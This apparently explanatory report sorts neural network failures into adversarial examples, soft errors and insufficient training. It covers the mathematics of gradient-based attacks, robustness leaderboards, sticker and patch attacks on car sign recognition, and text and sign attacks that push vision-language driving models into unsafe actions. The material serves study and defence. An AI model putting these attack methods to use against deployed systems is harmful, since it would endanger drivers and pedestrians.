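# Adversarial examples, soft errors and insufficient training as causes of neural network failure

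## What it means for a neural network to fail, and three causes

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of the object in the picture. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training uses examples to set the many numbers in it, called weights. Neural networks recognise road signs, read medical scans and write text, and all of them sometimes give wrong answers.

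A neural network can give a wrong answer for several reasons. Someone may have altered the input to mislead the network, which makes the input an adversarial example. The chip may have corrupted a number while storing or computing it, which is a soft error. Or the input is genuine and the hardware works, but training did not prepare the network for inputs of that kind, which this report calls insufficient training. The report treats these causes separately mainly because different groups of engineers study them and fix them in different ways.

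### From input to answer

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. For a whole layer this comes to

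h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b the constants (which training also sets, so they count as weights) and σ the fixed function. The results h are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins. A language model does much the same, with a score for each possible next fragment of text. It appends the fragment it picks to the input and starts again.

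To carry out these sums, a chip stores each weight as a short string of bits, fetches it from memory, multiplies, and writes the activations back for the next layer. Each bit is a physical state that a stray particle or a dip in voltage can disturb. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, gives the example of a weight of 0.5 whose sign bit flips. The weight becomes −0.5, and the error spreads undetected through the later layers. A wrong weight in memory stays wrong for every input until someone reloads it, whereas a wrong activation normally affects only the current output.

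Training starts from random weights and a collection of n examples with known answers. For each example i there is a penalty ℓᵢ(w), the loss, which grows as the network's scores move away from the right answer. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the average loss, makes the change and repeats the process many times over, in search of weights w that minimise

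(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w)

That formula covers only the inputs in the collection, so good answers on new inputs depend on how closely they resemble the old ones. It also normally counts every example equally, which worries safety engineers. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety engineering typically calculates risk by multiplying how often a situation arises by how severe its consequences are. A rare and deadly situation hardly affects the average loss unless the developers give it extra weight or add more examples of it.

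### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build dependable computers have long distinguished a wrong result from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines widely used terms for this distinction. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". For example, a particle strikes a memory cell (fault), which leaves a weight with the wrong value (error), and the network labels a lorry as a bridge (failure).

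A soft error is therefore a wrong value inside the machine, not a wrong answer. Avižienis and colleagues use the term more broadly than most work on neural networks does, to include the effects of software bugs that nobody can reliably reproduce. Here it means only a temporary corruption of data that leaves the hardware undamaged.

A fault often causes no failure that the user sees. The fault can lie dormant, and an error can vanish when the machine overwrites the bad value, or do no harm because nothing uses it. Engineers call it masking when a hardware fault leaves the final answer unchanged. Errors can spread widely in a network because one unit feeds many units in the next layer. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that soft errors propagate across a large number of neurons (units) and accumulate, so that a normal distribution (a bell curve)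 describes the combined disturbance. But the answer changes only if the disturbance is big enough to give a different answer the highest score.

The other two causes fit the chain less well. Insufficient training is a fault from the development phase that lies dormant until an input triggers it. An altered input is an external fault, and Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it in. A failure on an adversarial example thus has two causes, the attacker's change to the input and the vulnerability in the network. Which of them to blame is partly a choice, which the word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault allows for. The error is also hard to locate in such a case, because every activation follows correctly from the weights and the input.

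Whether something has failed also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a car that meets a road sign requiring it to stop, of a kind its network never trained on. The network does not recognise the sign, so the car may drive on. But if the network mistakes it for another sign that requires a stop, the car stops anyway, and the network's failure does not become a failure of the car. In the University of Illinois doctoral dissertation *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild*, Jha (2021) reports that adversarial attacks and random transient faults had an almost negligible effect on the safety of an autonomous vehicle, because the rest of the system compensated for them. Jha also criticises research that equates a model with the vehicle around it, which is a reason to interpret results about a network on its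 own with care.

### The three causes defined

For an input x, y(x) is the right answer, f(x) is the answer that the intended calculation gives with the trained weights, and g(x) is the answer that the machine returns on a particular run. If the hardware works correctly, g(x) = f(x).

**Adversarial example.** The network is right about x, so f(x) = y(x). Someone then chooses a change δ such that

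‖δ‖ ≤ ε, y(x + δ) = y(x), and f(x + δ) ≠ y(x)

The bars measure the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single number in the input. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The middle condition excludes changes that alter the correct answer, such as turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives nearly the same definition, with a human judge in place of y, but adds that an adversarial example "does not necessarily involve an adversary". By this definition, any misclassified input close to a correctly classified one qualifies, even if the change came from camera noise. The narrower sense, in which somebody made the change on purpose, is awkward because the same pixels may or may not be an adversarial example, depending on how they were produced. It is still more useful for estimating how often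 a failure will happen, because an attacker searches for the most damaging δ within the budget, while noise is random.

A **soft error** occurs when, during a run, a stored or computed value temporarily differs from the one the intended calculation would have produced. If the difference reaches the output, g(x) ≠ f(x). Ordinary rounding does not count, because developers accept as part of the design that chips adding the same numbers in a different order may produce results that differ in the last digits. The definition does not involve y, so a soft error such as a flipped bit could in principle turn a wrong answer into a right one.

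**Insufficient training.** The machine computes what it should, g(x) = f(x), and nobody has tampered with x, but f(x) ≠ y(x) for inputs that occur in use, and better data or further optimisation would have prevented the error. The last condition is hard to check, but without it this category would include every failure that the other definitions exclude.

Insufficient training covers two shortcomings. The more common is a coverage gap, where some kind of input that occurs in use is rare or absent in the training data. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when assembling many of the existing datasets, so a detector will generally class the rider as a pedestrian. They regard some gap as unavoidable, because a finite dataset has to represent a practically infinite variety of road scenes. A network with a coverage gap can still perform very well on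 its training examples and on any test drawn from the same source. The other shortcoming is insufficient optimisation despite adequate data, for instance because the developers stopped training too early. Such a network makes mistakes even on its training examples.

Some inputs defeat people as well. A hurried pen stroke may be a 1 or a 7, and a distant shape in fog may be a post or a child. Here y(x) has no settled value, or the input does not contain enough information to settle it, and more training on the same kind of input cannot help. Statistical learning theory keeps these cases separate by writing a network's error rate as a sum:

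error rate = ambiguity + limits of the network's form + limits of the data + incomplete optimisation

Only the last two terms in the sum correspond to insufficient training. The sum also rests on the assumption that the training examples come from the same source as the inputs the network receives in use, which coverage gaps violate.

The formulas for an adversarial example and for insufficient training are similar because in both, sound hardware computes f correctly but f is wrong. They differ in where the input comes from, so more training data might remove adversarial examples too, a question for a later section. Soft errors are less similar, since the same input with the same weights should give a different output once the corruption is gone.

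### Where the division comes from

The division into three causes has no obvious inventor. Research on each cause developed in a separate field (computer security, hardware reliability and statistics), and authors writing overviews have combined the three in slightly different ways.

The closest precedent, a fault classification by Avižienis and colleagues, predates modern neural networks. They classified faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises inside or outside the system and whether anyone intended harm. These viewpoints would allow 256 combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. They sorted these into development faults, physical faults and interaction faults, which are all faults that come from outside the system during use. Insufficient training would belong with the development faults, soft errors with the physical faults and adversarial examples with the interaction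 faults. They called the groups "partially overlapping". For example, a cosmic ray is both a physical fault and an interaction fault, as is one of their own examples, in which an attacker warms a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that break the software's security. Deliberately flipping bits in a neural network is a modern version of this attack.

*Robust AI* uses a scheme close to this report's, with "three pillars" of system-level faults, input-level attacks and environmental shifts. Its system-level faults include permanent chip failures as well as soft errors. Its environmental shifts are changes in the world after training, which can create coverage gaps, but a dataset can also be inadequate from the start. Stopping training too early does not clearly fit under any of the pillars.

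Jha's dissertation lists uncertainties that come from the system (such as transient failures), the environment or data (such as inputs unlike the training data), and the model (such as inadequate training). It therefore separates missing data from inadequate training, while this report groups them together. Attacks have no category of their own because a disturbance at any level may be "malicious or random".

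A newer proposal classifies limitations by whether developers can hope to fix them. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, distinguish limitations that come from a network's "nature", meaning its built-in mathematical form, from those that come from its "nurture", such as biased data, poor labels or insufficient training. Better data can often fix the second kind. They suggest that vulnerability to adversarial examples may belong to nature, because of how networks draw boundaries between answers when each input consists of very many numbers, but this is disputed. The scheme leaves out soft errors because they are a property of the machine the network runs on.

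### How car standards divide the same ground

Car makers have to assign each of these causes to a team and a procedure, and the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) show how they do it. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers departures from a design that is assumed to be safe (g ≠ f in the notation above). A car that relies on cameras and machine learning can be dangerous even when it works as designed, because it can misread the road. ISO (2022) addressed that problem (f ≠ y) in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

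| Standard | Source of danger | Nearest cause |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Random hardware failures, and systematic faults in hardware or software | Soft errors |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies: a specification or performance that falls short although nothing has broken | Insufficient training |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities | Adversarial examples |

The boundaries are partly a matter of convenience. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which would bring them under ISO 26262, but it treats them separately because they need different countermeasures.

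Adversarial examples are the least settled case. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, yet Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch apply the standard's model of cause and effect to an adversarial patch that hides a stop sign from the network, just as they do to the unfamiliar sign. The network's brittleness is the insufficiency, and the patch is the condition that triggers it. This seems to describe the mechanism correctly, but it leaves out the attacker, who can choose the time and place. Pavlitska and colleagues would analyze safety and security together for each weakness of the network, because the two can overlap. In one entry on their list, an attacker deliberately puts an object of a previously unseen kind in front of the car. This is both an attack and a coverage gap, and it doesn't involve a small δ.

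ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), written specifically for AI in cars, followed in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It has its own three categories: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. This list has design mistakes in place of attacks. In practice the work is divided further. A worked example from BSI, the British standards body, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a traffic-sign recogniser but covers only functional insufficiencies, assuming that someone else handles hardware failures and faults in the computing platform. ISO has already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, as it did ISO 21448 in October 2025, so these divisions may change.

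### Causes outside the division

Software bugs are the largest omission from these three causes. If a program gives the network each photograph's colour channels in the wrong order, the machine computes something its developers never intended, as with a soft error, but it does so every time and without a particle or voltage dip causing it. *Robust AI* mentions bugs alongside changing environments, which is an odd pairing. Lasting chip defects also fall outside the strict definition of a soft error, though their effects on a long training run can look much the same.

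Data poisoning is also hard to classify. An attacker plants bad examples in the training data so that the network learns bad weights, but doesn't alter the inputs it receives in use. *Robust AI* classifies this as an attack. Under the classification of Avižienis and colleagues, it would be a malicious development fault. A developer who saw only the finished network could easily mistake it for insufficient training.

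A network can also learn the wrong task well. For example, it may learn to predict which videos people click on when its owners wanted videos that people are glad to have watched. Avižienis and colleagues call the underlying mistake a specification fault, meaning that the system matches its specification but the specification is wrong. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. The way people use a system can also cause failures. ISO 21448 covers drivers who stop paying attention and drivers who believe that an assistance function is on when it is off.

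A failure can also have more than one cause. Avižienis and colleagues observe that investigators often trace a system failure to several faults that were present together. For example, a network trained on few night scenes may still recognise a pedestrian in the dark, but with only a narrow margin between its top two scores. A flipped bit that would have been harmless in daylight can then change the answer.

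## Images altered by an attacker: the CIFAR-10 benchmark and traffic signs

Most research on adversarial examples uses small photographs, because an attack runs the network many times and each run takes less computation on a small image. The standard collection is CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly attacked the recognition of traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 results are much more precise than the traffic-sign results, but they assume an attacker who knows every weight in the network and controls every pixel. The traffic-sign results assume an attacker who can print an image and attach it to a sign.

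### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image with a change that people could hardly see. They found each change by searching for whatever most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, an effect researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore design a change on their own network and try it on one they cannot inspect. The largest test on commercial cars, described below, depended on transfer.

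In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that training on adversarial examples could help a network but had been impractical because the original search ran a separate, slow optimisation for each example. They also argued that linear classifiers, which only add up weighted inputs, have the same weakness, so it is not specific to deep networks, as was commonly thought. Their method was much faster because it treats the network as if it were linear close to the image.

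### Computing the worst small change

The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can also show how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number, with the weights held fixed. If g is the list of these responses (the gradient), then for a small change δ

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible. The perturbation budget allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and no term in the sum affects another, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the input number by ε, and where gᵢ is negative, to lower it by ε. In short,

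δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), as far as the approximation holds, and takes about as much computation as processing one training example.

The approximation gets worse further from x, so a single full-sized step may miss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g at x + δ), −ε, ε)

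Here α is the step size, and "clip" is the projection, which moves any number outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. The method is called "descent" although the attacker increases the loss. Attackers often start from several random points within the budget and keep the most damaging result.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, it replaces the average loss on the examples with the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

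min over w of (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓᵢ(w) at xᵢ + δᵢ ]

The training program attacks each picture using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures, with their original labels. It repeats this with the new weights. If each attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Projected gradient descent only estimates the inner maximum, because it finds a change that raises the loss without proving that it is the worst one. A developer who trains and tests against the same weak attack can produce a network that resists only that attack.

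### Why random noise misses the weakness

A linear example shows how much it matters whether an attacker raises or lowers each number in a picture. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "aeroplane". Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each number by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, which is 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

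An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total the same way. The total then moves by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down, most of the pushes cancel. The typical movement (the standard deviation) is then

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The ratio is √3,072, or about 55. Both changes alter every number by the same amount, so a person would find them equally faint.

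If a picture of a cat has a total of 0.5, the attacker needs to alter each number by only a little over 4/255 to get it classified as an aeroplane. A random pattern that uses the full 8/255 would have to land about 29 standard deviations from its average to do the same, which has a probability below one in 10¹⁷⁹. To move the total by 0.5, a typical random pattern would have to change every number by about 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1, which would destroy the picture. The ratio also grows with the size of the image, and is about 443 for a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels.

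Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found much the same in real networks, which are not linear. They trained 45 small networks on CIFAR-10, one for each pair of classes, with an average accuracy of 94% on test pictures. For each picture that a network classified correctly, they computed the gradient once and moved along it until the answer changed or they reached a fixed limit. The answer changed for between 70% and almost 100% of the test pictures, depending on the pair.

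They then tried 2,000 random noise patterns on each picture they had successfully attacked. They scaled each pattern to the same Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) as the smallest attack that had worked on that picture.

| Length of the noise compared with the attack | Attackable test pictures that at least one of the 2,000 patterns flipped |
|---|---|
| The same | 0% to 0.26%, depending on the pair of classes |
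| Twice | 0% to 1.47% |
| Five times | 0.10% to 16.57% |
| Ten times | 4.73% to 58.79% |

Even the last row overstates how effective the noise is, because a picture counts if just one of 2,000 patterns changes the answer. At ten times the length, 83 of the 2,000 patterns changed the answer for one picture of a cat, and only 4 did for one picture of an aeroplane.

Sutton and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which each class of picture fills a ball in a space with n dimensions. The balls overlap almost completely, and a flat boundary runs midway between their centres. In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. Almost every picture is therefore on the correct side of the boundary but very near it, and a short step straight towards the boundary changes the answer. A random step almost always runs nearly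 parallel to the boundary. If the pictures are evenly spread through balls of radius 1, the chance that random noise of length r produces a wrong answer is at most

(1 − (c / (1 + r))²)^(n/2)

where c is half the distance between the centres. With c = 0.05, r = 0.1 and 10,000 dimensions, that comes to about one in 31,000, although the noise is twice as long as the step needed to cover the distance c.

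In a variant of the model with no gap between the classes, noise produces wrong answers fairly often, regardless of the number of dimensions. So the small margin that makes a network look stable also hides its weakness from random tests. Testing a sign reader on thousands of noisy pictures will show an engineer something about how it handles noise from a poor camera, but almost nothing about how it would handle an attack.

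Adding random noise to the training pictures does not cure the weakness either. When Sutton and colleagues retrained nine of the networks this way, the share of pictures they could attack changed little in most cases. Very strong noise mainly did harm, cutting test accuracy for ships and lorries from 95.8% to 74.6% and making the network for cats and deer slightly easier to attack. Mild noise may also have been counterproductive, because in all nine pairs the average successful attack was smaller on the retrained network than on the original. Adversarial training works better because it includes the one direction in thousands that matters. A later section discusses why that direction exists and whether more data would remove it.

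### How researchers measure robustness

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of networks trained to withstand attacks. It lists each network's clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test pictures it gets right) and its robust accuracy (the share it still gets right under a standard attack called AutoAttack). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes AutoAttack as an ensemble of four methods with no settings to tune. This is useful because people who test their own defence have little reason to tune the attack well.

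Two of the four methods are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss function they maximize. FAB searches for the smallest change to the picture that changes the network's answer. Square Attack tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that bring the network closer to a wrong answer. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can expose a network that only appears robust because its gradients are misleading. A picture counts as safe only if none of the four methods makes the network misclassify it.

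Small departures from the procedure affect the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and tests on a quarter of the images, and its figures are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with that of ordinary networks. The models fall into four groups by image dataset and perturbation budget. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

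| Test | Models | Most robust model: robust / clean accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost, against the best ordinary model | The same, against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each number within 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% / 93.6% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length within 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% / 95.51% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each number within 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% / 75.13% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
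| ImageNet, each number within 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% / 78.80% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is probably the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models differ from the adversarially trained ones in design as well as training. For 94 of the 184 matched models, though, Bunzel used an ordinary network with a related architecture, because nobody had published the accuracy of one with the same architecture. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points across the four tests.

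Under the most common test (the first row), the best model correctly classifies 936 of every 1,000 unaltered pictures, and AutoAttack can turn 183 of those into mistakes. An ordinary network would get almost every attacked picture wrong, but the best ordinary network makes only about 5 mistakes per 1,000 unaltered pictures, compared with 64 for the robust model. If every mistake counts the same, adversarial training reduces the total only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. The threshold would be lower if the comparison were with an ordinary network of similar design, or if mistakes under attack did more damage, which is likely when the attacker chooses when to attack.

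Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled. When Bunzel examined it in July 2026, the newest model dated from 2024. The top model on CIFAR-10 was MeanSparse, which adds a post-training step to an already robust network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a different model of the same architecture first, so the order is uncertain. Progress may have stalled because the problem is hard, or because researchers have lost interest in images only 32 pixels wide.

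These scores are a poor guide to what could happen on a road. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign does not know the weights of the car's neural network and cannot adjust each pixel by three hundredths of its range. But they can turn a small area completely black or white, which a budget of 8/255 does not allow.

### Stickers on traffic signs

A printed attack has to work from several distances and angles, in changing light, and through a camera that blurs it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks therefore usually need much larger changes than digital ones. The usual way to design them is to maximise the average loss over many simulated views of the sign:

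maximise over δ: the average, over views T, of ℓ(T(x + δ)), with δ = 0 outside the sticker

Each transformation T moves, brightens or distorts the picture as actually approaching the sign might. People must still read the sign correctly, but the attacker's change is now limited mostly by the area it covers.

*The Outline of Deception* credits Eykholt and colleagues (2018) with the first such study of traffic-sign classifiers. They put printed black-and-white stickers on real signs and misled the network the stickers were designed for, which was a research model and not part of a car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions.

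Results from a single car are weak evidence about other cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars of recent model years, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They recreated three published attacks, including the 2018 stickers, and tested them on these cars. All three attacks aim to hide a sign from the car. The team designed the stickers using two publicly available object detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars' own recognition systems.

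One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. Each combination was driven three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, so it succeeded in 6 of 90 drives, or 6.67%. The average in the original papers' transfer tests was 51.6%.

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car. One of them used the 2018 stickers, even though the original study had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. An attacker could not count on a sticker working against any given car, but a low average success rate across cars does not mean that the vulnerable model is safe.

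Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because it includes every sale by five brands, and they tested only one model from four of those brands. They also drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it had far more chances to recognise the sign than it would on a road.

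### Why a car is harder to fool than its network

Those extra chances matter because of a design feature that Wang and colleagues discovered and call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had stood.

With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work every time the car might recognise it, while an attack that makes the car see a false sign has to work only once. Suppose that the car has m separate chances to recognise a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. Then

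chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With five chances and p = 0.5, the results are about 3% and 97%. Successive camera images are not independent, so these figures overstate the difference, but the second is still clearly higher.

Researchers had usually reported the average success over all distances, which obscures how much success depends on distance. When Wang and colleagues used the 2018 method to hide a sign from a detector whose weights they knew, it succeeded on 57% of images on average. It worked almost always from beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers signs would recognise this one as it got close, and the success rate calculated for such a car at normal speeds was only 6.6%. By the same kind of calculation, a false sign from a different attack succeeded 87.6% of the time against the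 detector it was designed for, whose weights were known, and 64.2% of the time on average against six other detectors. Planting false signs may therefore be the more realistic threat, and would probably make cars brake suddenly, but the tests on the four cars covered only hiding signs.

Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the one car that failed had it. The attacks may transfer unreliably to an unknown network, as some of them did even in the laboratory. The failure in these tests was in a symbol on the driver's display, and a driver looking at the road would still have seen the stop sign.

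### Driving systems that describe the road in words

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text and answers in text. It might describe a pedestrian at a crossing and recommend braking. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three such research systems in a driving simulator. They put one printed pattern on the advertising panel of a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and another on a motorway billboard next to a concrete barrier.

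They assumed that the attacker could query the model but not see its weights, so they had to estimate the gradient. They added a faint random pattern to the current design, subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the model's outputs for the two versions. Using twenty such pairs per round for 150 rounds took about 6,000 queries. A single random pattern would be unlikely to fool the model, but each pair gives a little information about the gradient, and the attacker combines this information across pairs.

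The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards the crossing, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the attack, they made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The errors lasted six to eight frames in a row at half-second intervals, so requiring a few frames to agree would not have removed them. One model, Dolphins, mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames before the attack and 21% during it. Another, LeapVAD, still mentioned the pedestrian in almost half the frames under attack but often recommended the unsafe action.

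These figures are far higher than those for commercial cars, but the two sets of tests are hardly comparable. Fernandez and colleagues could query a model thousands of times while designing the pattern, and they never printed it. They argue from earlier research that weaknesses found in simulation carry over reliably to physical systems. The results of Wang and colleagues are a good reason to doubt this, at least for products whose design the attacker does not know. Fernandez and colleagues also report no trial with a random pattern of the same size on the panel, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from optimising the pattern and how much from putting something very strange in the scene.

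The simulated car also had only one camera. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to attack driving models that receive six camera views at once. According to the report, such a model can combine evidence from several cameras, so altering one small region may achieve less. In the second phase, entrants had to attack a hidden model, so transfer was central again.

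If a model can read, an attacker may be able to mislead it with ordinary words instead of a strange pattern, as Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) did in *CHAI*. In one example, a person held up a sign that read "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing. The driving system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly stopped, but it drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word. By searching over wording, colour, size and position, they reached a success rate of 81.8% on that driving system in simulation and at least 87% in the best case on a small robotic vehicle. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* reports that success varied greatly with the AI model.

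This only loosely fits the definition of an adversarial example. The right answer is still the same, since a careful driver would ignore the sign and wait for the pedestrians, but the change is large and visible, and no perturbation budget would describe it. Adversarial training against changes of 8/255 addresses a different problem.

Attacks on the text that such a system receives differ even more from the CIFAR-10 pattern. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) left the camera images unchanged and corrupted the written instructions to NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models with odd capitals, scrambled words and stray characters. In simulated drives, they applied one random corruption per step, without searching for a harmful one, and still pushed the car's path off course in up to 72% of cases. By contrast, random noise of the same size as a successful attack almost never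 fools an image classifier. Faulty speech recognition could produce similar text without any attacker, which would make this failure look more like insufficient training. Simple filtering rules removed much of the problem.

### Tracing an accident to an adversarial example

All of these results come from researchers who attacked test systems, and none involved an accident on a public road. They show what an attacker could do under certain conditions, but not whether anyone has caused a crash this way or how often people try.

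To attribute a crash to an adversarial example, an investigator would need the camera images and the exact version of the network. Running the network on the images with and without the suspicious marks would show whether the marks changed the answer. The investigator would then try random marks of the same size and contrast. If those also changed the answer, the network was probably bad at reading dirty or damaged signs, which is a coverage gap. If only the original marks changed it, deliberate design becomes much more likely. The investigator would still have to show that the wrong answer led to the crash, since the driver or another part of the car might have been expected to correct it.

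A sticker would remain on the sign as evidence, but Burbano and colleagues also consider an attacker who shows the message on a removable display and deletes it afterwards. The car's recording might then be the only trace of the attack.

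## Objects and people missing from the training data

A network can misread a road sign that nobody has tampered with because its training data contained few signs of that kind. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss this gap because developers usually take the test images from the same source as the training images.

### Why rare inputs have little influence

Suppose that a kind of road scene makes up 0.1% of what a network sees in use but only 0.001% of its one million training images. Only ten training images then show it. The average loss that training minimises is

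0.99999 × (loss on common scenes) + 0.00001 × (loss on rare scenes)

If one training image in 100,000 shows a rare scene, a change to the weights that lowers the loss on common scenes by 0.00002 lowers the average loss over all training images even if it raises the loss on rare scenes by 1.9. With the usual loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer), a rise of 1.9 divides that probability by almost seven. Training also processes images in small batches. With 256 images per batch, about one batch in 390 contains a rare scene, and the batches in between can undo what the network learned from it.

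A large network can often fit all of a million training images, including the only ten that show a particular kind of scene. But ten images show little of how much such scenes vary. If all ten show dry roads in daylight, the network has to extrapolate to wet roads at night.

Suppose that the network gets 40% of the rare scenes wrong and 2% of everything else. Its error rate in use is

0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 2% ≈ 2.04%

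A test of 10,000 images drawn like the training data has about a 90% chance of containing no such scene. A test of 10,000 images from actual use would contain only about ten, which would produce four of the roughly 200 mistakes. The total number of mistakes varies by about 14 from one test to the next by chance. To estimate the 40% error rate on these scenes to within 10 points, a developer would need about 90 of them, which would take about 90,000 images from use or 9 million from the source of the training data.

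Whether an extra 0.04 points matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a mistake in one of these rare scenes does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the rare scenes account for two thirds of all the harm.

### Faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) looked for unequal error rates in commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company Face++.

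| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government collection intended to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people. On a test with that mix, the same Microsoft service would have had an overall error rate of about 2.2%.

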